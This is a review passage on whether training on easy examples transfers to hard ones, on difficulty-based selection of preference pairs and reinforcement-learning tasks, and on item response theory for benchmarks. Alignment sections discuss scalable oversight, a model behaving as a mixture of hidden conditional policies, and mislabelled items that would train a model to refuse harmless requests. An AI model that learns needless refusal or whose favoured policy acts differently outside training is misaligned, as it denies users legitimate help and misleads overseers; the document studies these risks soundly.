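The numbers from different models also aren't on the same scale. In the reasoning experiment by Bao and colleagues, step-by-step solutions to the same items averaged 4,143 tokens for Qwen3-8B and 755 for Phi-4-14B. A 2,000-token solution would therefore suggest an easy item if it came from Qwen3-8B and a hard one if it came from Phi-4-14B.

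## Does training on easy examples carry over to hard ones?

Hard examples cost more to label than easy ones, and their labels contain more mistakes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues note in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) that in some specialised areas of physics, even people who hold or are studying for a PhD get as many as 40% of objective questions wrong. Good labels will become scarcer as models take on work that nobody can check. Alignment researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of giving a model useful feedback when people can't tell whether its output is right. One hope is that a model trained on easy examples with reliable labels will also behave well on hard ones.

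### The optimistic result

Hase and colleagues tested whether training on easy examples carries over to hard ones, using seven measures of hardness. Six describe an item in human terms: its school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking it requires (from recall up to evaluation), the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh, minimum description length, uses several copies of one model, each fine-tuned on a different amount of data. It averages the probability the copies give to the item's correct label, and a low average means a hard item. The researchers computed this measure with small models and tested a much larger one, which imitates people supervising a model more capable than they are.

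The items came from four datasets: school science questions (ARC), high-school and college questions in five subjects from MMLU, yes/no trivia that requires combining facts (StrategyQA), and grade-school maths word problems (GSM8K). The main model was Llama-2-70B. The simplest "training" method put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. The other two methods used 160 examples each. One trained a linear classifier on the model's internal activations, and the other, QLoRA, trained a small set of added weights.

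The result is a ratio of gains in accuracy, all measured on hard test items:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

Transfer can be measured as the accuracy gain from training on easy data divided by the gain from training on hard data. If accuracy is 40% before training, 56% after training on easy data and 60% after training on hard data, the ratio is 16/20, or 80%. The ratio usually fell between 70% and 100%. On ARC and MMLU, easy examples in the prompt worked as well as hard ones. Results were weaker on GSM8K with QLoRA.

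The ratio fell as the difference in difficulty grew. For college science questions, prompts with eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and prompts with third-grade examples recovered 57%. Ten examples can't have taught the model college physics, and Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, largely regardless of how hard the question is. They also tried trivially simple examples in the right format, and accuracy still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so the model was getting more from the examples than their format.

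Training on easy examples can even give better accuracy on hard tests than training on hard ones. When hard examples cost twice as much to collect, easy examples gave better accuracy for the same budget more often than not. On the MMLU questions, easy examples also gave better accuracy once 10% of their labels were wrong, assuming that hard examples have twice the error rate.

### Difficulty from people and from selected models

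Grade levels and word counts are crude measures of difficulty. In *Easy2Hard-Bench*, Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) instead gave every item in six datasets a numerical difficulty. They based these ratings on human results for three datasets, including the competition problems of E2H-AMC. For the other three (GSM8K, ARC and the common-sense test WinoGrande), they fitted item response models to the answers of thousands of language models on a public leaderboard. Of the formulas they tried, the 1PL and a 1PL with a guessing floor worked best.

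Kordi and colleagues also wanted these difficulties to match human judgement, so they ran a greedy search for the subset of models whose difficulty ranking agreed best with human annotators. Some of the agreement with people therefore comes from this choice of reference population. In a survey, 50 participants compared 100 pairs of problems per dataset, with five votes on each pair. The fitted difficulties matched the majority best on GSM8K. Many participants said they couldn't easily rank the ARC and WinoGrande pairs, so there may not be much of a human ranking to match on those datasets.

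Ding and colleagues then split the training items of three datasets into seven difficulty bins and fine-tuned a model on each bin, plus one on a random mixture of the same size. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo for the two maths datasets and a small GPT-2 model, retrained on chess games, for chess puzzles. Compared with the model trained on the mixture, the models trained on single bins did best when the training and test items were similar in difficulty. For chess, this pattern held over a wider range of difficulties. On both maths datasets, training on the harder bins gave much poorer results than training on the mixture.

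### Ten bins and thousands of models

Kordi and colleagues estimated difficulty without matching it to human judgement. They fitted the 1PL separately to each of six datasets, using the answers of every available model on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that ran open models on standard benchmarks. They then sorted each dataset's items by difficulty and divided them into ten equal bins, from 0 (easiest) to 9 (hardest).

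| Dataset | Content | Items | Models | Items per bin (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 1,170 | 5,611 | 117 |
| BBH | Assorted reasoning tasks | 5,250 | 4,354 | 525 |
| GSM8K | Maths word problems | 1,319 | 5,870 | 132 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 12,032 | 4,359 | 1,203 |
| MATH | Competition maths | 1,324 | 4,437 | 132 |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 756 | 4,433 | 76 |

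They rejected the richer formulas because the results made little sense. The 4PL placed questions that no model had answered in the middle of the scale, since a ceiling near zero can explain every model failing a question, however hard it is. With a guessing floor, the fit attributed correct answers on some easy questions to lucky guesses and rated those questions as hard.

The bins depend only on the order of the items, so counting how many models failed each item would probably have produced the same bins. The strength of this difficulty measure comes from its huge panel of models, and the formula adds little.

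As a check, Kordi and colleagues ran two newer Qwen3 models that had not been used in the fit. The models' accuracy fell consistently from the easy bins to the hard ones. This supports the order of the bins, although an average over a hundred items can fall smoothly even if many individual items are in the wrong bin.

The training experiment used seven instruction-following models: four from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and three Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion. For each bin, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of each model on that bin alone, for five passes through the data, and tested it on the other nine bins. Each heatmap cell shows the change in accuracy from the original model.

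Gains were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank with distance. At large distances they turned negative in both directions, which means that the fine-tuned model did worse than the one it started from. The datasets differed a good deal, though:

- On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-14B trained on bin 0 did well on nearby easy bins but got quickly worse from bin 5 upwards.
- On BBH, training on the hardest bins lowered accuracy on easy questions.
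- On ARC, accuracy barely changed, whichever bin supplied the training data.
- On GSM8K, the Qwen2.5 models gained moderately across difficulties, while the Llama models gained nothing on most bins.

Kordi and colleagues conclude that neither easy nor hard training data reliably helps across the whole range of difficulty. They also warn that a model that scores high on very hard benchmarks may not be able to handle easy questions.

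### Hard for people, hard for models

The same study compared fitted difficulty with human measures of difficulty, and most rank correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3. The highest were 0.56 for answer length on MATH and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps on GSM8K. Neither correlation held on other datasets. The correlation was −0.08 for the number of steps on MATH and −0.28 for answer length on MMLU-Pro, where questions with longer answers tended to be slightly easier for models.

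One MMLU-Pro item shows how a high-school question can end up in the hardest bin. The task is to find the smallest sample that gives a poll a margin of error of at most 2.5% with 95% confidence. The standard formula gives 0.25 × (1.96/0.025)² = 1,536.64, so the pollster needs 1,537 people. The ten options include both 1,536 and 1,537. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got the item wrong. The grade level reflects that a school course covers the method, but it doesn't account for a wrong option so close to the answer.

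These weak correlations don't show that different things are hard for people and models, because grade levels, step counts and answer lengths are rough guides to what people get wrong. In the experiments by Bao and colleagues, difficulty estimates based on students' actual results on E2H-AMC tracked models' failures moderately well. The MATH data also contain only Level 5 problems, the hardest of five levels assigned by people, so they can't show whether Level 5 problems are harder for models than Level 1 problems. Hase and colleagues used wider ranges of difficulty and found that accuracy fell as items got harder on each of their human measures.

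### Do the studies conflict?

Kordi and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to the optimistic result, but the three studies differ in nearly every part of their design.

| | Hase and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of difficulty | Six human measures, one from models | Human results, or models chosen to match people | Thousands of models |
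| Training data | An easy or a hard group | One of seven bins | One of ten bins |
| Method | Prompting, linear classifier, QLoRA | Supervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning of all weights |
| Comparison | Untrained model and model trained on hard data | Model trained on a random mixture | Original model |

The most important difference between the two studies is what they compare. Hase and colleagues asked how much of the benefit of training on hard data can be gained by training on easy data, while Kordi and colleagues asked whether training on a difficulty bin improves the original model at all. Kordi and colleagues' heatmaps omit cells where the training and test bins match, because those would test a model on its own training items. The heatmaps therefore don't show how a model trained on bin 9 scores on new items of the same difficulty, and that score is needed for the denominator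 of Hase and colleagues' ratio.

The answers to these two questions can both be true even when they seem to conflict. Suppose an instruction-tuned model already scores 80% on hard items, and training on either easy or hard data leaves that score unchanged. Easy data is then as good as hard data, but neither produces any gain. This may have happened on ARC, where easy and hard examples did equally well in one study and no bin made much difference in the other.

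Kordi and colleagues give more importance to how difficulty is measured. If human and model difficulty are nearly unrelated, the items that people find easy include some from every model-based difficulty bin. Training on them therefore means training on a mixture, in which every hard test item has a counterpart of similar model difficulty. This is a good explanation of part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because the optimistic result also held when Hase and colleagues defined hardness by models. Ding and colleagues also found their ridge using human-based difficulties for competition maths and chess.

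Finer bins don't explain much either. For three of their measures, Hase and colleagues took the bottom and top 30% of examples as easy and hard. In a ten-bin scheme, these would be bins 0 to 2 and bins 7 to 9, which are seven bins apart on average, compared with a maximum of nine. However, a single bin is much narrower than 30% of a dataset, and a model may adapt too closely to such a uniform set of examples.

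The training method probably accounts for more. Five passes of fine-tuning over a hundred examples can damage a model's weights, which prompting leaves unchanged. Kordi and colleagues saw this on MATH, where fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions pushed every model well below its original accuracy. They avoided the problem by replacing those solutions with correct ones written by Qwen or Llama models. The style of the solutions alone can evidently lower accuracy, so a negative cell doesn't necessarily mean that the difficulty gap caused the drop. Models also produce fewer correct solutions to hard problems, so the hard bins may have kept more of the harmful originals.

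Answer length could also have inflated the scores. The evaluation cut off every response at 256 tokens, which is short for a worked solution. A model that learned to write shorter answers could finish more of them and appear better at maths. This might explain some of the gains on GSM8K, though damage and brevity would both have to vary with distance to produce the pattern around the diagonal.

Other training methods seem to carry over better than plain supervised fine-tuning, the method behind both ridges. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several methods on tasks that can be represented as graphs, training only on small graphs. All of them except plain supervised fine-tuning improved accuracy on larger graphs, and reinforcement learning did best. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained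 by reinforcement learning on MATH problems of Levels 1 to 3 solved 29.0% of Level 4 problems. The same model trained on all five levels solved only 12.5% of them. But supervised fine-tuning doesn't always fail. Hase and colleagues used a form of it, QLoRA, which worked well on three of their four datasets.

Another possible cause is that bins of different difficulty may contain different tasks, which can be checked without a new model. BBH is a collection of tasks, and its easiest bin includes items like "(not True) and True and False". If whole tasks cluster at certain difficulties, neighbouring bins share tasks but distant bins don't. A model trained on logic puzzles and tested on Boolean expressions then faces a change in subject as well as difficulty. MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, could have the same problem. Repeating the analysis within a single task would separate the two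 effects. Of the six datasets, GSM8K is the closest to a single task, and training did carry over better there for the Qwen2.5 models.

The evidence for training on easy data is strongest when a model already has the skill and needs only a little training to use it. There is much less evidence that fine-tuning on a narrow band of easy items improves performance everywhere. A mixture of difficulties looks safer. Ding and colleagues found that a mixture worked better than hard bins on their maths datasets, and *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports a similar result for on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model gives feedback on a student model's own answers. Students trained only on grade-school problems, or only on extremely hard ones, generally did worse than those trained on a more varied set. Kordi and colleagues trained only on single bins, so their results can't show which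 mixture is best.

### Wrong labels in the hardest bin

Hard bins may also contain more items with wrong answer keys. If an item's key is wrong, every model that solves the item correctly is marked wrong, so the item looks extremely hard. Suppose 1% of a dataset's items have wrong keys and all of them land in the hardest of ten equal-sized bins. Then 10% of that bin's keys would be wrong, and a model trained on it would get much worse data than the overall 1% rate suggests.

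Kordi and colleagues read samples from the hardest bins and found no systematic mislabelling. In GSM8K, they found five wrong labels in the hardest bin, less than 4% of it. If these were the only errors among the 1,319 items, the overall error rate would be about 0.4%, so wrong labels could be about ten times as common in the hardest bin as in the whole dataset. Counting the errors in the easier bins would show whether they are.

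Either way, five bad examples in about 130 are unlikely to explain why training on hard data failed to help. In the noise experiment by Hase and colleagues, training on easy data worked better than training on hard data only when about 20% of the hard labels were wrong. In benchmarks with more faulty items, the hardest bins could have that many wrong labels, and their effect would be easy to mistake for a failure of hard-to-easy transfer.

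A wrong label on an alignment item can also teach a model the wrong behavior. Suppose someone labels a harmless request as harmful, so that only a refusal counts as a pass. Nearly all models will answer it and fail, so the item will land in the hardest bin. A developer who trains on that bin to make a model more cautious will then be teaching it to refuse harmless requests.

### From reasoning to alignment

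All of these experiments tested skills with known answers. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the experiments can show about scalable oversight, because measuring success on hard items requires reliable labels, and the real problem arises when there are none. The experiments can only imitate that situation by hiding labels that exist.

Human difficulty is also the more relevant measure for oversight. The hardest ARC bin for models includes a third-grade question about a rolling ball that someone pushes in the direction it is already moving. Any adult can label it, so it poses no oversight problem, no matter how many models get it wrong. Model-based difficulty is more useful for predicting where training will have an effect. A developer who wants to know whether human labels will be enough needs items that people struggle to label. Items that models fail are a poor substitute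 because the correlations are low.

The idea that easy data brings out existing knowledge is encouraging for alignment, since a pretrained model has read a great deal about what counts as harmful or dishonest. But easy alignment items may be consistent with more than one rule. A model can correctly refuse blatantly harmful requests by recognising harm or by reacting to alarming words. Only harder items, such as a harmful request in innocent language or a harmless one in alarming language, can distinguish the two. If people can't label these items reliably, they may not find out which rule the model learned.

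*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a related way that training results can mislead. A model may behave like a mixture of policies, each with its own rules for what to do in which circumstances, and training can change which policy the model expresses without changing the policies themselves. Success on the training examples would then reveal little about behaviour elsewhere, because the favoured policy might act quite differently under other conditions. The demonstrations are deliberately simple and artificial, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

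GSM8K and ARC items have correct labels, unlike some alignment items, such as the contested political claims that Canavan and colleagues used. But the design of Kordi and colleagues would transfer to alignment items that do have labels. A researcher could fit the 1PL to many models' refusals, train a new model on the requests that nearly every model refuses, and test it on those that most models comply with. The test would also need harmless requests, to catch a model that had learned to refuse everything.

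## Choosing preference pairs and reinforcement learning tasks by difficulty

Much alignment training uses judgements about which of two responses is better, or an automatic check that rewards good answers, rather than correct solutions for the model to copy. Trainers still have to decide which examples are worth using, and they nearly always judge difficulty with the model being trained or a closely related one.

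### How a model learns from preference pairs

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one chosen and one rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on such pairs while keeping a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. Each response gets an implicit reward,

r = β log(π / π_ref)

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference assign to the response, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the reference. The loss for one pair is

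loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both rewards are 0 and every pair has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. With β = 0.01, a common setting, a reward gap of 0.4 means training has raised the chosen response's log-probability by 40 relative to the rejected one's.

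### Removing the hardest pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured a preference pair's difficulty in two ways. The first, the "learned step", is the point in training after which the reward gap on a held-out pair stays above 0.4. The second is validation loss, which they used for large datasets because finding the learned step requires testing the model after every update. They split the data randomly into two halves, trained a DPO model on each half, and computed each pair's loss under the model that hadn't trained on it. They did this for three splits, training six models in total, and averaged the three losses for each pair.

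Unlike the uncertainty signals in the maths experiments, this signal uses the label. A model that ranks the rejected response far above the chosen one has low uncertainty but a high loss.

Gao and colleagues followed 300 pairs from UltraFeedback, a large set of prompts with rated responses, through 40 training runs. They trained each of four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on ten different subsets. The models learned the pairs in much the same order in every run. For each model, the average learned step and the average validation loss had a correlation of 0.92 or 0.93. Averaging removes noise, so the loss from a single run would be a rougher measure of difficulty.

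They then trained four models with DPO on two datasets, using either all the pairs in random order, all the pairs from easy to hard, or only the easiest 50–60% in random order. With the easy-to-hard order, performance rose while the models trained on easy pairs and dropped when they reached the hard ones. The easy subset worked about as well shuffled as sorted, so most of the benefit came from leaving out hard pairs rather than from the order.

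The full method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback in order of difficulty. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judge compares each trained model's responses to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Starting model | Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
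|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 8.4% | 6.2% |
| Mistral-7B | DPO, all pairs | 15.1% | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Selective DPO | 27.1% | 28.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 6.2% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO, all pairs | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Selective DPO | 24.9% | 25.3% |

These gains are large, but Mistral-7B did worse on the GSM8K maths problems, scoring 14.5% after Selective DPO compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. Gao and colleagues give two reasons: many of the hard pairs involve maths, and the model often gave correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

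The best cut-off rose with model size. Gao and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models from easy to hard on Argilla-7k, a smaller dataset of about 7,000 pairs, and fitted a parabola to the win rate during training. The fitted win rate peaked after the easiest 64% of the data for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. A parabola gives only a rough estimate of the peak, and all three models belong to one family, but each size had ten runs.

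Pairs that were easy for the smallest model also tended to be easy for the larger ones. This resembles IRT's use of a single scale for item difficulty and model ability, with stronger models higher on it. The match isn't perfect, since the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with a difficulty ranking from the 3-billion-parameter model than with its own.

### Are the hardest pairs mislabelled?

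Gao and colleagues argue that most hard pairs exceed the model's capacity rather than being mislabeled. In one test, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the hardest 40% of pairs, and performance still dropped. This is weak evidence, because if a quarter of those labels were wrong, swapping all of them would make the other three-quarters wrong. In a better test, they swapped only the labels that a separate reward model disagreed with, and Mistral-7B's raw win rate rose only from 12.5% to 13.1%.

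Yet their own examples suggest that the labels partly explain why the hardest pairs are hard. In the three easiest Argilla-7k pairs, the chosen response is plain and the rejected one is babyish and full of giggles. Among the three hardest, one prompt asks the model to punctuate a short phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected response does that, while the chosen one adds a long description of the route. In another, the chosen response is gushing and the rejected one is only the word "Yes." A model that has learned from most of the data to prefer plain answers will get these pairs "wrong" however capable it is. Validation loss therefore combines at least two things: how subtle a preference is and how far it departs from the other preferences in the dataset.

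### Difficulty as a gap between ratings

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defined the difficulty of a preference pair without training a model. It used the ratings that a language model had already given each response in UltraFeedback, subtracting the rejected response's rating from the chosen one's and treating pairs with a small gap as hard.

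They agree that hard pairs are bad for DPO. When they trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each of three gap ranges, win rates fell as the gaps narrowed. They suspect the cause is likelihood displacement. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen response drops by 20 and that of the rejected one by 100. With β = 0.01, the reward gap is 0.8 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37, although the model is now far less likely to write the chosen response.

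Their method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the easier pairs, then uses supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses of the harder ones, which directly raises the probability of those responses. With a threshold of 0.5 rating points, 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs counted as hard. The results below are for Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
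|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO, all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| MixDPO, threshold 0.5 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| MixDPO, threshold 1.0 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| MixDPO, threshold 1.5 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

Fine-tuning on the hard pairs under the new objective, rather than discarding them, improved the length-controlled rate while barely lowering the raw one. But the benefit is sensitive to how the pairs are split. A threshold of 1.5 sends about half the pairs to supervised fine-tuning and leaves the model with a lower raw rate than it had before training. Swapping the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest tenth reduced the two rates to 8.7% and 30.3%, about the same as Selective DPO. MixDPO also scored lower than ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended answers (16.6% against 20.4%).

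These results only partly replicate Gao and colleagues' findings on Selective DPO. The method improved the raw win rate here but not the length-controlled one, so longer answers may explain much of the gain. When Pang and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, Selective DPO had a raw win rate of 1.1%, against 20.3% for ordinary DPO. The two groups used different judges, and Selective DPO may need retuning for each setting.

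### A pair can be easy by one measure and hard by the other

One UltraFeedback prompt is a greeting that asks how the model has been. In the chosen response, the model explains that it has no feelings and offers to help, while in the rejected one it says it is doing well. Both responses are rated 7, so the pair is as hard as possible when difficulty is measured by the rating gap. But a model could easily learn from other pairs to mention that it is an AI. The losses for this pair aren't published, but if training had raised the chosen response's log-probability by 80 relative to the rejected one's, the loss would be 0.37 and the pair would count as easy.

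The ferry pair, whose validation loss is among the highest in Argilla-7k, could show the reverse. Suppose a rater who likes detail rated the long response 9 and the short one 5. The gap of 4 would make the pair easy, but a model whose log-probabilities had moved apart by 60 in favour of the short response would have a loss of 1.04 on it.

The two groups disagree about how closely rating gaps and validation loss match as measures of difficulty. Gao and colleagues found that rating gaps barely differed between pairs with low, medium and high validation loss. Pang and colleagues report a clear positive correlation between gap and loss and treat it as agreement between the measures. But a positive correlation would mean that pairs with wide gaps, which Pang and colleagues call easy, have higher losses, so the paper may have reversed the sign of one measure. These findings don't establish that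 either measure can replace the other in training.

### Pass rates in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the model writes its own responses and training makes the successful ones more likely. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each task and compares them with one another. If R is an answer's reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, its weight in the update is

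advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

When all the answers to a task pass or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. If four of eight answers pass, the advantages are +1 and −1, and their absolute values add up to 8. If only one passes, its advantage is +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each, for a total of 5.3. The total is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that pass, so it peaks when half of them pass. Easy tasks also waste more groups, because at a true pass rate of 95%, only about a third of groups of eight contain any failure.

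This is why trainers usually measure difficulty by the current model's pass rate. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) argue more formally in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* that the divergence between the starting model and the best possible one is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the starting model's pass rate and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. This bound doesn't hold in general. At p = 0.5 and β = 0.1, it gives 12.5, but their exact formula gives 4.3. The expression is a good approximation only when β is large, and at β = 0.1 the exact divergence peaks near a pass rate of 10%, so the argument from group advantages is safer.

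Their experiment is more useful. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on maths problems with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per problem. They discarded any problem whose pass rate fell outside a chosen band and drew another, so every update used 16 problems. The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks.

| Filter | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 26.3% |
| Current pass rate between 0 and 1, exclusive | 27.3% |
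| Current pass rate between 0.2 and 0.8 | 29.8% |
| Current pass rate between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1% |
| Current pass rate between 0.4 and 0.6 | 29.9% |
| Fixed before training, by the starting model | 26.3% |
| Fixed before training, by a larger model | 28.4% |

Filtering to the 0.3–0.7 band raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 39.6% to 41.8%. Filters that removed only easy or only hard problems did worse than no filter. Even dropping only the problems that every answer failed lowered the 3B model's average to 24.9%. This is odd because those problems give no signal about correctness. Differences of about a point may be noise.

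Answering a problem 16 times and then discarding it wastes computation. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted every generated token, including those in discarded answers, and fixed their hypotheses before running the tests. Their filter uses a regression on the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt to predict success before the model writes anything. From 24 candidate problems, it picks the six whose predicted chance of success is closest to one half, plus two at random.

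With equal token budgets, the filter raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on Qwen3-0.6B over 54 paired runs and by 0.8 on Qwen2.5-1.5B over 60. It made no significant difference on four other models. A method that discards uniform groups after generating them lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Choosing problems by their human-assigned difficulty level did not improve accuracy.

Singh and colleagues also found a problem with the usual explanation, that the filter helps by increasing the share of groups with both passes and failures. At the standard learning rate, the filter increased that share in every setting but raised accuracy in only some. A better predictor of accuracy gains was whether the model was likely to fail the average candidate problem. If it is, choosing problems with a predicted success rate near 50% makes training easier; otherwise, it makes training harder. This rule held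 in five of six preregistered tests. In two of those, aiming for a predicted success rate of 25% instead of 50% lowered accuracy by 2.8 and 1.0 points.

Filtering mostly sped up learning. On Qwen3-0.6B, the gain shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5 when training ran twice as long, and doubling the learning rate without any filter worked just as well. If the learning rate is poorly tuned, fixing it is probably a better first step than filtering.

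### The distance between ability and difficulty

What a trainer needs in all these cases is how far an item lies from the model in training. In the 1PL this is θ − b, which equals the log-odds of a pass:

θ − b = log(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, items with pass rates from 0.3 to 0.7 have difficulties within 0.85 units of the model's ability. A pass rate therefore measures the distance between difficulty and ability directly, without any other models or a common scale. But it combines the two, and the model's ability changes during training.

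Suppose training raises θ by 1.5. A task that began with a 50% pass rate is now at 82%, and one that began at 20% is now at 53%. A list of suitable tasks drawn up before training would include the first task and leave out the second, although the second is now the suitable one. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) raises the same concern about GRPO curricula with fixed difficulty estimates. This shift in pass rates may explain why Bae and colleagues gained nothing by filtering on the starting model's pass rates but gained 3.5 points by filtering on current ones, with the same 0.2–0.8 band.

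A trainer who has fitted difficulties could avoid measuring every task again. Updating the pass rates of 10,000 tasks with 16 answers each takes 160,000 answers. The trainer can instead hold the difficulties fixed and estimate only the model's new ability, θ, as Hofmann and colleagues do when they test a new model. Under the 1PL, one answer to each of 50 tasks with difficulties near the model's ability gives θ a standard error of about 0.28. Subtracting each task's difficulty, b, from θ then updates all 10,000 distances between ability and difficulty.

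This works only if each item's difficulty stays the same during training, and training can easily change it. Training a model on a particular task makes that task easier for it without much improvement elsewhere, and training on algebra may help with algebra far more than with geometry. *FADE* (2026) deals with this by using IRT with several abilities during reinforcement learning. It updates its estimates of the model's abilities as results come in and treats each item's difficulty as fixed.

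A fitted difficulty also describes a population of models, whereas GRPO needs the results to vary across one model's attempts at the same task. Suppose half the models at a given ability always pass a task and the other half always fail it. The fitted chance of a pass is 50%, but no single model will produce a group with both passes and failures. Anyone using b to choose tasks should check the model's actual pass rates on a sample of them.

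### IRT in actual training runs

No published training run appears to have selected preference pairs or safety prompts by a difficulty fitted with IRT. The closest work either uses IRT on other data or uses other difficulty measures on preferences:

- *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) applied DPO to pairs of safe and unsafe responses, ordered by how well the model already told them apart. Compared with its baseline, harmful responses on unfamiliar prompts fell by 13.6 percentage points. The ordering came from the model's own margins.
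- *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selected 10% of the pairs by the reward gap in a model already trained with DPO.
- *ZPD Detector* (2026) matched fine-tuning examples to a model's ability with the 1PL formula, but seems to have rescaled other difficulty scores to obtain b, which isn't the same as fitting it to many models' answers.
- *ThinkPrior* (2026) started reinforcement learning with difficulty estimates from outside the model in training, then added that model's own results as they arrived.
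- *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) fitted difficulty and discrimination to the criteria used to grade answers, and so reduced the number of criteria that a judge had to check. It did not use them to choose training tasks.

*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) describes an older example from text classification. Lalor and Yu (2020) fitted item difficulties, re-estimated the classifier's ability at every pass through the data, and chose training examples whose difficulty matched that ability. This full version of the θ − b method worked better than curricula based on rules of thumb. Together with the difficulty bins of Kordi and colleagues, it shows that a similar trial on alignment data is technically possible.

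### What counts as a pass when people disagree

Such a trial would first need to define a pass. For a preference pair, the natural definition is that the model gives the chosen response a higher reward than the rejected one. Every result then depends on which response is labeled as chosen, so swapping the labels on the hardest pair in the dataset would make it the easiest.

The Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of preferences, gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B as σ(r_A − r_B), where r is how good each response is to that person. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that labels are more reliable when the gap in r is wider and can be noisy when the responses are very similar. The formula looks like the 1PL, but it compares two responses instead of a model and an item.

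Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A. If A is the official answer, a model that always ranks A first passes every time. If each annotator's vote counts separately, the same model agrees with only 60% of them, and no model can do better. The item then has a ceiling, like the d in the 4PL, caused by annotator disagreement rather than model ability. Disagreement also affects the DPO measures. A model that matched a 55–45 split exactly would have a reward gap of 0.2, below the 0.4 that Gao and colleagues required to count a pair as learned.

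Without an answer key, one could try to infer the correct labels from annotators' votes. Wullschleger and colleagues did this by fitting IRT to the votes, estimating the correct labels, the annotators' abilities and the items' difficulties together. They started from the majority vote and alternated between updating the labels and updating the other estimates. On most of their six datasets, the estimated abilities closely matched those fitted with the correct labels, while the difficulties were less reliable.

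All six datasets had correct answers, such as the species of an animal. Whether advice should be blunt or gentle has no correct answer, but the method would still have to treat one answer as correct. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that the ability estimates of annotators with valid minority views could be biased. The estimate for a model trained to serve that minority would be biased too, and the pairs on which it differed from the majority would look like failures.

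It is more honest to define a pass relative to a stated group of annotators and fit the model separately to each group with enough votes. Tied pairs, such as the greeting with two ratings of 7, should stay out of the response matrix because either response could equally be the chosen one. They can still be useful for supervised fine-tuning, which needs only good responses and not a preference between them.

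## Weak items and missing difficulty levels in existing benchmarks

Researchers have used item response theory far more to audit finished benchmarks than to choose training data. An audit can find items that reveal little about the models of interest and difficulty levels at which the benchmark has no items. The methods need only a response matrix, so they apply to refusals as well as to maths, but the clearest examples come from capability benchmarks.

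### Why a better model can get almost the same score

*Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, 2021) showed that items differ greatly in how much they reveal about a system's ability. It used the answers of 161 systems to SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark.

One of their thought experiments shows how a normal-looking leaderboard can fail to separate the best models. A third of the items have difficulties between 0 and 1, a third between 2 and 3, and a third between 6 and 7. Every item has a discrimination of 3. The leading model has an ability of 4 and a challenger has an ability of 5. Both models pass nearly all the easy and medium items and fail nearly all the hard ones, so the challenger's expected score is only about one percentage point higher.

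They also found that when choosing a small sample of items to rank systems, selecting items with high discrimination or Fisher information worked better than selecting at random, while selecting the hardest items worked worse.

### Fitting the 4PL with neural networks

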